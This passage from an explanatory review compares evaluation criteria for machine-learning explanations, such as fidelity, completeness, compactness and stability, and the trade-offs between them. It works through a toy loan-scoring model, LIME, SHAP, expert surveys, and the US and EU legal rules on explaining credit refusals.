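The guarantee holds only when all the rates come from the same cases. The rule agrees with the model for 98% of past applicants, but if the lender began to see all 16 combinations of entries equally often, the two would disagree for 5 in every 16 applicants, or 31%. Even if the model's error rate stayed at 10%, the rule's error rate could then be as high as 41%.

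Conversely, two accurate predictors must have fairly high output fidelity to each other, even if neither was built to imitate the other. If a surrogate and a model are each wrong about 10% of applicants, they can disagree about at most 20%, though they may still use different reasons. This argument doesn't apply to attributions and rationales, which make no predictions of their own.

Accuracy is therefore partly redundant as a criterion for surrogates, since the model's accuracy and the surrogate's fidelity already limit how accurate the surrogate can be. Dembinsky and colleagues leave accuracy out for a different reason. It suits only some forms of explanation and measures performance against the real outcome instead of the model.

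### Is a single vocabulary possible?

In the most thorough recent attempt, Dembinsky and colleagues sorted more than 400 metrics into 41 groups and matched each group to one or more of their seven criteria. Of the 41 groups, 32 match only one criterion, which suggests that the categories are workable. Fidelity has by far the most groups, with 18 that measure it directly and three that measure it in part.

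But the new vocabulary has its own problems. In it, "coverage" means whether a method can explain every case, while in the *Anchors* paper it means the share of cases that meet a rule's conditions. "Efficiency" combines computing time with portability and translucency, so it includes both how fast a method runs and whether it needs access to the model's internals. Comprehensibility is missing because measuring it requires people, and compactness is used as a substitute.

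The team also merges correctness and completeness into fidelity, arguing that they are too hard to separate in practice. This loses information that a user might need. The rationale "delinquency and inquiries" is correct, since both entries raised the score, but incomplete, since it leaves out two entries that together added 4 points. An applicant who saw only a verdict of "low fidelity" would not know whether to distrust the reasons given or ask for the missing ones.

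Papers that start from formulas can also disagree about what a metric measures. Subhash and colleagues classify comprehensiveness, the fall in score when a rationale's features are removed, as a test for features that a rationale includes wrongly. DeYoung and colleagues introduced it to test whether a rationale had captured all the features the model needed. The loan example supports DeYoung's reading. Adding an irrelevant entry to "delinquency and inquiries" would leave its comprehensiveness at 5.5, so the metric would not detect the mistake. Subhash's reading makes sense only when every rationale has the same length, because an irrelevant feature then takes the place of a relevant one.

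Some researchers still use older lists. *EXCODER* (2026), on explanations for time-series classifiers, uses the Co-12 names from 2022. It measures coherence as agreement between different explanation methods, whereas Nauta and colleagues define it as agreement with people's prior knowledge and beliefs. Two methods could agree with each other and still contradict what every credit officer knows, so results reported under the same name may not be comparable.

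A common vocabulary seems most feasible for properties that involve comparing two explanations. Most of the confusion around consistency, stability, continuity and robustness would disappear if researchers stated whether the input, the random sample, the model or the explanation method changed between the two. For example, "50 runs on the same file" is clear whichever term a researcher uses. Completeness similarly needs a statement of what the explanation is supposed to cover.

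Agreement is less likely when the dispute is about aims. Dembinsky's team counts plausibility among its seven criteria, but Subhash and colleagues deny that it is a useful property of an explanation. In their view, a faithful explanation that looks implausible succeeds because it exposes a fault in the model. The two teams understand plausibility in much the same way, so a shared definition would not resolve their disagreement.

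## Trade-offs between the criteria

Even if researchers agreed on what each criterion meant, one explanation could not always satisfy all the criteria. Some conflicts are logical, so no method can avoid them. Others come from the form of the explanation, such as a list with one number per feature, and disappear when the explanation takes another form. The rest come from weaknesses in current methods, which better methods could fix.

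### Fidelity against compactness

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built this conflict into LIME, their method for explaining a single prediction. LIME looks for the explanation g that minimises the sum of an error and a penalty:

LIME objective = L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π) = sum over altered inputs z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f is the model being explained and g is a simple model, usually a weighted sum. L is the local error, in which π(z) gives more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, measured for example by the number of non-zero weights. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues set this penalty to zero for up to K non-zero weights and to infinity beyond that. They kept K the same for every case but suggested that it could depend on how much the user can handle.

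The loan model shows what the error term measures. Suppose all possible removals from the refused applicant's file count equally, and delinquency and inquiries keep their exact values of 3 and 2.5. Any remaining error comes from short history and high utilisation. Removing either or both lowers the score by 4. If each gets an attribution of a, then:

mean squared error = [0² + (a − 4)² + (a − 4)² + (2a − 4)²] ÷ 4

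The four terms are for removing neither entry, only one, only the other, and both. The table also includes shorter and longer explanations.

| Short history | High utilisation | Correction if both are removed | Numbers in the whole explanation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 2 | 12.0 |
| – | 4 | – | 3 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2 | – | 4 | 2.0 |
| 8/3 | 8/3 | – | 4 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 4.0 |
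| 4 | 4 | −4 | 5 | 0 |

No pair of attributions can bring the error to 0, because each would have to equal 4 and the two would also have to add up to 4. (The weighted sum with a constant of −1, described earlier, has an error of 1, but only because it may also be wrong about the applicant's actual score.) Adding a joint term removes the error completely but gives the reader one more number to interpret.

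The best number of numbers to include depends on the penalty for each one. With a penalty of 1, the five-number explanation has the lowest total, 5, compared with 5.33 for the best four-number explanation. With a penalty of 2, the best explanation has four numbers, and with a penalty of 3, it has three. The right penalty depends on the reader and can't be determined from the loan model.

The conflict here comes from the form of the explanation. A lender could replace the five numbers with three items: "short history together with high utilisation, 4; delinquency, 3; inquiries, 2.5". This version is exact and has fewer parts than the B-Shap attribution, but readers must understand that removing either the short history or the high utilisation removes all 4 points.

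The weights in LIME's objective also matter. If removing both interacting entries counts only a quarter as much as removing one, the best attribution for each rises from 8/3 to 10/3. If removing both doesn't count at all, an attribution of 4 for each is exact. An explanation can therefore become more faithful just because the researcher chose weights under which it has to cover fewer changes.

For complicated models, changing the form of an explanation isn't always enough to make it both faithful and interpretable. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a trade-off between the complexity of the environment, the AI's performance, complete faithfulness and interpretability. Earlier results covered particular forms, such as attributions or decision trees, but this one applies to any type of explanation.

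Counting the possible decision rules shows why some limit of this kind must exist. Four yes-or-no entries allow 16 files, and there are 65,536 possible rules for approving or refusing them. An exact explanation must distinguish the lender's rule from all the others. With 20 entries there are about a million possible files, and most rules for deciding them have no exact description shorter than roughly a million yes-or-no symbols, in any language. The loan formula is short because it is one of the rare regular rules. Real models also have regularities, so the count proves that the conflict can be unavoidable but not how severe it is for a given model.

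A short explanation can also be accurate on average but less accurate for the cases it describes. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares fidelity, averaged over all the cases near an input, with relevance, which covers only the nearby cases that the explanation's own features pick out. The two measures ranked explanation methods differently. For example, the earlier rule that refuses everyone with a short history and high utilisation agrees with the loan model on 15 of the 16 combinations of entries, but its one mistake is among the four combinations it refuses. Its error rate is 6% overall but 25% for the applicants it refuses, who are the most likely to read it. The paper proves a limit on how far the two measures can diverge under certain conditions, and finds that for explanations short enough to be useful, a small average error is usually a reliable sign of relevance.

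### Fidelity against accuracy

Zhou identified a conflict that no change of form can remove. Suppose a network gets a case wrong. Extracted rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy (agreement with the true answer), and rules that correct it lose fidelity (agreement with the network). It follows that:

fidelity + accuracy ≤ 2 − network's error rate

If the network is wrong about 10 of 100 borrowers, rules that copy it perfectly have 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. Rules that correct every mistake and change nothing else have 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy. Rules that correct half the mistakes have 95% for both.

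The trade-off between fidelity and accuracy was a practical problem for Zhou, whose extraction algorithm produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one configuration, and high accuracy and moderate fidelity under another. Several other researchers had found that extracted rules predicted new cases better than the original network. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's level.

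Zhou proposes dropping either fidelity or accuracy, depending on the goal. Researchers who use a network as a step towards an accurate model that people can read should judge the rules by accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, since it doesn't matter whether the rules resemble the network. Those who want to understand the network itself should replace accuracy with fidelity, because rules that are more accurate than the network hide its mistakes.

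The distinction is useful to the lender. If it plans to replace its model with a rule list, it should prefer the list that best predicts repayment. If it has to explain a refusal, it needs the factors that actually produced the refusal, even if the applicant would have repaid. A developer looking for faults in the model has an even stronger reason to want an explanation that reproduces the model's mistakes.

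People can confuse fidelity with accuracy when they build a surrogate to explain a model and then use it to make decisions. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, note that a surrogate of a whole model can replace the original on new cases. A lender that did this would need to test the surrogate's accuracy separately, because its fidelity to the old model would no longer matter to new applicants.

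### Fidelity against stability

An explanation is most stable when it is the same for everyone. If a lender sent every applicant the attribution "2, 2, 3, 2.5", its maximum sensitivity would be 0, the best possible score. Yeh and colleagues point out that any constant explanation gets this score, even if it is nonsense. But a faithful explanation has to change where the model's behaviour does, so it cannot be constant unless the model's behaviour is too.

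But many explanations change far more than the model does. Yeh and colleagues prove that when this happens, the explanation's infidelity must be high for some nearby input. Removing the excess change can then improve both criteria. One way is smoothing, which replaces an explanation with the average of the explanations for nearby inputs.

Smoothing can help or harm, as the peaked utilisation model shows. Its score rises until 60% utilisation and then falls. The table shows the gradient averaged over a range of inputs on either side of the applicant's. The infidelity test raises and lowers utilisation by 5 percentage points, and maximum sensitivity is measured over inputs within 2 points of the applicant's.

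| Range averaged | Gradient at 59% | Maximum sensitivity at 59% | Infidelity at 59% | Gradient at 50% | Infidelity at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 5 points each way | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 20 points each way | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.024 |

At 59% utilisation, the unsmoothed gradient correctly predicts the effect of lower utilisation but gets the direction wrong for higher utilisation. Averaging over 5 points includes gradients from the other side of the peak, which halves the infidelity and cuts the sensitivity by four fifths. Averaging over 20 points makes the gradient even more stable but slightly less faithful. It also introduces an error for the applicant at 50%, where the unsmoothed gradient was exact.

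Yeh and colleagues give a condition under which smoothing is guaranteed to help:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ [C₂ ÷ (1 − 2√C₁)] × average infidelity of the nearby explanations

C₁ is small when the model behaves similarly across the nearby inputs but their explanations contain large errors. C₂ is small when those errors point in opposite directions and cancel out. If the factor in square brackets is positive and below 1, the smoothed explanation is more faithful than the nearby explanations are on average.

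Their experiments used SmoothGrad, which averages an explanation over many noisy copies of an image. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, it reduced the gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For ImageNet photographs, infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. As the range of the noise on the digits was widened, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, as it does for the applicant at 59%.

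Methods that produce cleaner explanations can make different classifiers look alike. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared explanations of two image classifiers: an ordinary one and one trained to ignore tiny changes to the pixels. As SmoothGrad averaged over a larger number of noisy copies of each image, its maps for the ordinary classifier came to resemble the other classifier's gradient maps, with similarity rising by up to 1.4 times. Guided Backpropagation, which produces cleaner maps by letting only positive signals flow back through the network, increased the average similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. A user might conclude that the two classifiers work in much the same way.

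Subhash and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that smoothing reduces faithfulness. That claim goes beyond the result, because in this experiment Bansal and colleagues compared the maps with each other and did not test how well they described either classifier. Bansal's finding is also compatible with that of Yeh's team. In the steady utilisation model, the gradient is always 0.033. At 59%, it differs from the peaked model's gradient by 0.042 before smoothing and by only 0.008 after averaging over 5 points. Smoothing makes the gradient more useful for predicting the peaked model's score, but less useful for telling which of the two models the lender uses.

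Another way to get both stability and fidelity is to change the model. Yeh and colleagues found that training a digit-recognition network to resist small malicious changes to its input made its explanations much better. The infidelity of its gradient explanations fell from 2.42 to 0.36, and their sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21. But such training can make predictions worse, so a lender that used it might explain its decisions more clearly but make more mistakes. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, a classifier trained to resist pixel changes was 56% accurate, compared with 76% for the ordinary version.

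Much of this conflict therefore comes from weaknesses in current methods. The criteria logically conflict only when smoothing erases a real change in the model's behaviour, such as the peak at 60%.

### Overall fidelity against equal fidelity

In the earlier example of unequal fidelity, the surrogate agreed with the loan model for 99% of men and 94% of women, or 97% overall. Suppose a second surrogate of the same size agrees for 96% of each group. It treats the groups equally but has lower overall fidelity than the first. This conflict comes from the limited form of the explanation, since a surrogate that matched the model perfectly would be equally faithful to everyone.

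Balagopalan and colleagues measured gaps in fidelity between groups, using data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. They found the largest gaps when they used LIME to explain neural networks. For the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women. For the law students, the racial group with the least faithful explanations was 21.4 points below the average, although overall fidelity exceeded 85% for every model they tested.

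The group with the worst explanations can be the majority. In the income data, its explanations scored 6.9 points below the average. This was about a third of the gap between the sexes, so the group must have made up about two thirds of the people.

Compact explanations made the problem worse. The gaps for LIME grew as it used fewer features. SHAP had no gap when it used the same features as the model, but had one when the researchers limited it to some of them. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) also found group differences in the quality of explanations, most prominently in fidelity and sparsity (the number of features an explanation uses). These differences were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear.

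It is less clear that closing the gaps lowers overall fidelity by much. Subhash and colleagues say that Balagopalan's team showed this trade-off, but the team only suggested that it was likely. Balagopalan's team retrained LIME's weighted sums with extra weight on cases that a first attempt had got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets and had no significant effect on overall fidelity. Training decision trees on equal numbers of cases from each group mostly failed to narrow the gaps.

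If there is a real trade-off, Balagopalan and colleagues suggest choosing the explanation with the highest fidelity for the group it serves worst. This rule would select the 96% surrogate over the one with 94% fidelity for women. Unlike a rule that only minimises the gap between groups, it would never select a surrogate with 90% fidelity for both groups over one with 99% and 94%.

They also simulated law-school admissions using explanations with an average fidelity of 85%. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between men and women in how often the admissions officer decided correctly. But the simulation's assumptions about how explanations affect people came from studies of a different task, so it doesn't show how large the harm would be in practice.

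### Completeness against compactness

Once a lender has settled which terms an explanation may use, completeness and brevity logically conflict, because an explanation that includes everything the model uses must get longer as the model uses more. If a model uses 200 features and each needs its own mention, a complete list has 200 items. Grouping related features under a name such as "payment history" shortens the list, but the applicant no longer knows which payment mattered.

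Completeness in the sense of contributions that add up requires much less extra detail. The shortened attribution "delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5" leaves out 4 of the refused applicant's 9.5 points. Adding "all other entries, 4" corrects the sum with one extra item, however many entries the lender combines, but the applicant still doesn't know what to change.

A limit on length can also make two tests of fidelity disagree. Earlier, "delinquency and inquiries" was the best two-entry rationale on sufficiency, and "high utilisation and delinquency" was the best on comprehensiveness. With all four entries, one rationale gets the best possible score on both tests, because removing everything takes away all 9.5 points and keeping everything preserves them. With three entries, the tests still conflict:

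| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, high utilisation, delinquency | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| High utilisation, delinquency, inquiries | 9.5 | 4.0 |
| All four entries | 9.5 | 0 |

Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure, proposed by an American bank, that compares refusal notices of a fixed length by the average B-Shap contribution of the reasons in them. Once the length is fixed, the lender has to give up one kind of fidelity, and the score used in the procedure determines which kind.

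### Local explanations, layers and curves

A common way to reduce these conflicts is to explain less of the model at a time. Among applicants with low utilisation, the loan score is exactly 3 × delinquency + 2.5 × inquiries. Among those with high utilisation, it is exactly 4 × short history + 3 × delinquency + 2.5 × inquiries. Each formula is a weighted sum, but no single weighted sum is exact for all applicants. The formula changes when an applicant's utilisation falls from high to low, so such an explanation needs to state where it stops applying.

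Even local explanations can't always be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggest estimating the explanation's error on the altered inputs, then showing that estimate to the user or using it to choose a different form of explanation.

A lender could also provide the explanation in layers, so that the applicant gets a short version first and a complete one if they want it. The refusal letter might begin with "a short credit history combined with high use of available credit, and a past late payment". A second page could give the points for each reason, and a third could give the full formula and the cut-off.

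The first layer is the weak point, because many people will read nothing else. If it named only the delinquency and the inquiries, readers would make the same wrong predictions as before, however accurate the later pages were. Subhash and colleagues mention a possible remedy called cognitive forcing, in which a system's design pushes people to engage with more detailed information, though this requires more effort from the reader.

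Researchers comparing methods can avoid choosing one balance for everybody. Subhash and colleagues report a proposal by Gilpin and colleagues to judge explanations along the whole curve from greatest faithfulness to least complexity. The effective complexity metric described earlier finds one point on such a curve. For rule lists that explain the loan decisions, some points to compare are:

| Refuse if the file shows | Conditions | Agreement on past applicants | Agreement on all 16 combinations |
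|---|---|---|---|
| (Approve everyone) | 0 | 92% | 81% |
| Short history, delinquency | 2 | 100% | 81% |
| Short history, high utilisation | 2 | 99% | 94% |
| Short history, high utilisation, and either delinquency or inquiries, as two separate rules | 6 | 100% | 100% |

As with the anchors earlier, fidelity depends on which cases are used to measure it. The two-condition version has perfect fidelity on past applicants, but only the six-condition version is exact for all 16 combinations. The four extra conditions are worth having if the lender's applicants might change.

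## Which criteria matter for which use

When criteria conflict, which one should come first depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor looking for discrimination may want every detail of a loan model, while a credit officer with a queue of customers needs something quick to read. Many practitioners lack guidance on how to choose. *Position* (2026) reports a survey in which 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

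### What experts and investors value

Liao and colleagues ran two surveys to find out how priorities change between six uses:

- model improvement, when a developer looks for faults to fix;
- capability assessment, when a new user wants to know what the system can and cannot do;
- decision support, when a credit officer decides whether to follow a recommendation;
- adapting control, when a user adjusts the system's settings or the data it uses;
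- domain learning, when someone studies the model to learn about its subject, such as why people default;
- model auditing, when an inspector checks whether the model complies with the law.

The first survey had 35 experts on explanations (32 researchers and three data scientists). Each considered one of five applications: investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. For each use, they rated the importance of 12 criteria on a five-point scale from "not important" to "very important". The second survey had 32 lay investors, recruited through Mechanical Turk, who rated the same criteria for an investment system. They first learned what the criteria meant from examples about film recommendations. They skipped the use "model improvement" because most had no experience of it.

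The table shows the experts' mean ratings for each use, followed by the overall means for both groups.

| Criterion | Model improvement | Capability assessment | Decision support | Adapting control | Domain learning | Model auditing | Experts overall | Lay investors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.26 | 4.20 | 4.54 | 4.30 | 4.38 |
| Translucence | 4.06 | 4.40 | 4.11 | 4.29 | 4.23 | 4.43 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
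| Model certainty | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.26 | 4.31 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.15 | 4.26 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.83 | 4.01 | 4.15 |
| Interactivity | 3.33 | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.31 | 3.86 | 3.89 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.94 | 4.20 | 3.97 | 3.63 | 4.14 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 4.37 | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Actionability | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 3.55 | 3.89 |
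| Compactness | 3.42 | 4.00 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 3.60 | 3.03 | 3.45 | 2.98 |
| Coherence | 3.18 | 3.54 | 3.17 | 3.46 | 3.03 | 2.97 | 3.23 | 3.71 |
| Personalisation | 2.67 | 3.63 | 3.43 | 2.94 | 3.57 | 2.57 | 3.14 | About 3.9 |
| Novelty | 2.88 | 2.51 | 3.20 | 2.91 | 3.17 | 2.37 | 2.82 | 3.04 |

Both groups put fidelity first overall, followed by translucence and model certainty, which researchers have few ways to measure. Experts' ratings of translucence varied least between uses, from 4.06 to 4.43.

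The importance of completeness varied most between uses, from 3.11 for decision support to 4.37 for auditing. One expert explained that completeness matters for understanding the whole system, but that someone making a decision mainly needs to know how certain the prediction is. Comprehensibility was less important for adapting control than for most other uses. Another expert said this was because people changing a system's settings have time to stop and think.

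The groups differed most on personalisation. Lay investors rated it about 3.9 and experts 3.2 across the same five uses. For adapting control, the means were 4.09 and 2.94. Experts rated interactivity higher for decision support, at 4.29 against 3.81. Liao and colleagues suggest that lay users may want a system to offer a suitable explanation without being asked, whereas experts imagine users asking follow-up questions. The two groups may also have understood the terms differently.

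Lay investors also rated comprehensibility more than a point higher than compactness. They may have wanted explanations to be clear without caring much whether they were short.

### Using the ratings as weights

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to choose an explanation method when a full test with real users would cost too much. A researcher would multiply a method's score on each criterion by that criterion's importance for the intended use, then add up the results.

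Suppose a detailed explanation scores 1 for completeness and 0.5 for comprehensibility, and a simpler one scores 0.5 for completeness and 1 for comprehensibility. Weighted by the experts' ratings, the detailed explanation scores higher for auditing (6.1 to 5.7), and the simpler one scores higher for decision support (5.5 to 5.1).

But a weighted sum lets strengths on other criteria make up for a disqualifying weakness. Fidelity has only 11% of the total weight for auditing, so an explanation that was completely false about the model could still get 89% of the maximum score. An auditor would do better to set a minimum standard for fidelity first and use the weights only for explanations that meet it.

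The ratings are also uncertain. Liao and colleagues recruited experts by asking 25 researchers to pass the survey on, so the respondents may share the views of a few professional circles. With samples this small, the gap between 4.30 for fidelity and 4.25 for translucence means little. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between the five applications, which was one reason Liao and colleagues gave lay users only one application. But each application had only about seven experts, too few to rule out moderate differences.

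Participants also rated each criterion separately, so they never had to give up one to get more of another. People may not separate the criteria in practice. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that participants tended to form one overall impression of an explanation. Their satisfaction depended most on whether they trusted the explanation and found the suggested change feasible, and less on completeness.

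### Testing criteria on tasks

The surveys measured what people thought would help them, which may not be what improves their performance. Nobody appears to have repeated the surveys, but Nofshin, Brown and colleagues tested three of the criteria on tasks in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024). They first ran the tasks with small decision trees as simulated users to predict which explanations would work best, then tested the predictions on 156 people, who answered questions about the health of imaginary aliens.

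Each participant did one task with one kind of attribution: as faithful as possible, stable between similar aliens, short, or both short and stable.

In one task, participants had to determine whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait, as an auditor might check whether a lender uses applicants' sex. Participants with the most faithful attributions did significantly better than each of the other groups. The forbidden trait often had a small effect, which these attributions could capture. This result agrees with the experts' view that fidelity matters most for auditing.

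In another task, participants said whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall after a change in one measurement. They did best with stable attributions, although across all participants the advantage was significant only over short ones. The score followed a long trend with small ripples. The most faithful attributions described the nearest ripple, while the stable ones described the trend. Nofshin and colleagues had measured fidelity close to each input, so the stable attributions were probably more faithful for the larger changes in the questions. The result may therefore be as much evidence about how to measure fidelity as about the value of stability.

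In the last task, participants predicted the model's output. When they had a time limit, the groups did not differ significantly overall. Among participants who scored in the top half of their group, those given short attributions scored higher than those given the most faithful ones. A credit officer in a hurry might therefore benefit more from short attributions than the survey ratings suggest.

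Seven of the 17 differences the simulation predicted appeared in the full group of participants, compared with 13 in the top half. Groups had a median of 10 people, so the experiment could easily have missed real effects. The results for the top half are weaker evidence because the researchers selected these people by their scores on the task.

The right explanation can also depend on what readers already know. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of language models' answers. People who knew how to solve a problem could check the answer without help. Those who were unsure were most likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw a short summary of the model's reasoning. Those with no idea how to solve it did better with explanations than with the answer alone, and arguments both for and against the answer made them less likely to accept a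 wrong one. A bank could need different explanations for experienced and new credit officers, even though both use them for decision support.

Personalisation may matter for refused applicants too. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants considered changes that would get rejected loan applications approved, and they differed in how much change they would accept in each feature. Advice to reduce credit utilisation, for example, is more useful to an applicant who can repay some debt than to one who cannot.

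Satisfaction is a poor substitute for such tests. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used a chess-teaching assistant to argue that almost any explanation does better than none on most measures, so comparing an explanation with none is a weak test of its quality. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found that people were most satisfied with rules and found them easiest to understand, but that counterfactual explanations might improve performance while satisfying people somewhat less.

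### Credit refusals in the United States

The law sometimes decides which criteria come first. In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the law behind refusal notices. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. Besides requiring accurate reasons, though not an account of how or why they counted against the applicant, it makes three other points:

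- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender must give the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.

The reasons must also be specific. The regulation, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, does not allow a lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

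These rules prioritise fidelity and including every principal reason, with some concern for compactness. They require much less comprehensibility. A lender could tell the refused applicant "length of credit history" and "utilisation" without mentioning that these reasons count only in combination.

The rules also apply to machine learning. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the CFPB said in 2022 that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty to give accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew that guidance in 2025 and changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but the notice requirements remain.

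### How one bank's method chooses reasons

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for selecting the principal reasons. Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed one, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that the lender can name in a letter.
2. Choose an approved applicant as the reference.
3. Use B-Shap to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors.
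4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

For notices of a fixed length, this is the ranking by average contribution mentioned earlier. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite it as a fidelity metric, then ask whether the form of the notice, the legal rules and the purposes of the law justify the choices behind it. They focus on two of these choices, how to treat interactions and which reference applicant to use.

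The loan example shows why interactions matter. The table compares notices with two reasons, using the original reference applicant and a cut-off of 6.

| Reasons in the notice | Average B-Shap contribution | Lowest score after correcting one named entry | Score after correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 2.75 | 6.5, refuse | 4.0, approve |
| High utilisation, delinquency | 2.50 | 5.5, approve | 2.5, approve |
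| High utilisation, inquiries | 2.25 | 5.5, approve | 3.0, approve |
| Short history, high utilisation | 2.00 | 5.5, approve | 5.5, approve |

The bank's method selects the first notice, the only one in the table that names no entry whose correction alone would get the loan approved. Correcting either entry that notice omits would lower the score more than correcting either one it names.

One purpose of the notices is to help people improve their applications and correct mistakes. If the credit file overstated the applicant's utilisation, the first notice would give them no reason to check it. Another purpose is to discourage discrimination, since lenders who must explain their decisions may be less willing to make them on forbidden grounds. That purpose requires true reasons, but it doesn't determine how to divide the points between two of them.

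The bank's method can also be defended, because it counts the joint 4 points only once, while a ranking by single corrections counts them in full for both entries. The notice has no room for numbers or an account of the interaction, so the lender needs a way to divide a joint effect between the factors. If "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the difference in scores, B-Shap is a reasonable way to choose them.

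Ranking by single corrections can also fail. Suppose another model adds 4 points if the file shows a short history, high utilisation or both. For an applicant with both entries, correcting only one leaves the score unchanged, so this ranking would give each entry 0 even though together they account for the 4 points. B-Shap would give each 2. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that the purpose of helping applicants is a reason against the bank's method but does not determine what should replace it.

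They more firmly prefer a reference applicant who only just qualified, because the notice explains why the lender refused the loan rather than approved it. The bank's method allows this, but its published example uses a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for each feature.

In the loan example, changing the reference can change the entire notice:

| Reference applicant's entries | Score | B-Shap for short history, high utilisation, delinquency, inquiries | Reasons with the largest contributions |
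|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | Short history, high utilisation |
| All except high utilisation | 5.5 | 0, 4, 0, 0 | High utilisation |
| All except short history | 5.5 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | Short history |

The last three applicants all barely qualify, so a lender that chooses a reference near the cut-off still has several possible notices. With any of the three as the reference, delinquency and inquiries contribute 0 because the reference applicant has those entries too, but the refused applicant would have got the loan without them. A notice that omitted both could therefore leave out a principal reason, which the rules forbid.

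The lender could instead group short history and high utilisation into one factor. With the original reference applicant, that factor would contribute 4 points and come first in the notice. But the applicant might not realise that changing either entry would be enough, and the lender would not have to explain this.

The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods, which compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for either applicants who narrowly passed or all applicants. These methods work for a traditional scorecard, where every factor has its own points. In the loan model, a short history has no points of its own, so the lender must decide how to treat the joint effect before using either method. Lenders may use other methods that produce substantially similar results, but this gives little guidance on interactions.

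### Explanations under European law

European law puts more emphasis on whether the person can understand and challenge the decision. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was in fact good.

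The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case in February 2025 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of the ruling, a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result.

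The loan formula alone would therefore probably not satisfy the Court, although it is perfectly faithful. A sentence such as "with low utilisation, we would have approved the loan" comes closer, but the lender would still need to explain how it used the other entries. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

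Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on most kinds of high-risk AI system. The right applies when a decision significantly affects someone in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, limits the right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it.

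An explanation of the AI system's role covers more than the model. If a credit officer can overrule the score, the applicant cannot learn from an attribution for the score whether the officer considered overruling it.

| Criterion | Regulation B | CJEU ruling | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Accurate reasons | What the company actually applied | Implied by "meaningful" |
| Completeness | Every principal reason | Which personal data and how the company used them | Main elements |
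| Compactness | More than four reasons unlikely to help | Concise | Main elements |
| Comprehensibility | A factor's relevance may remain unclear | Intelligible to the person | Clear |
| What would change the result | Not required | May be appropriate | Not stated |
| Model certainty and translucence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

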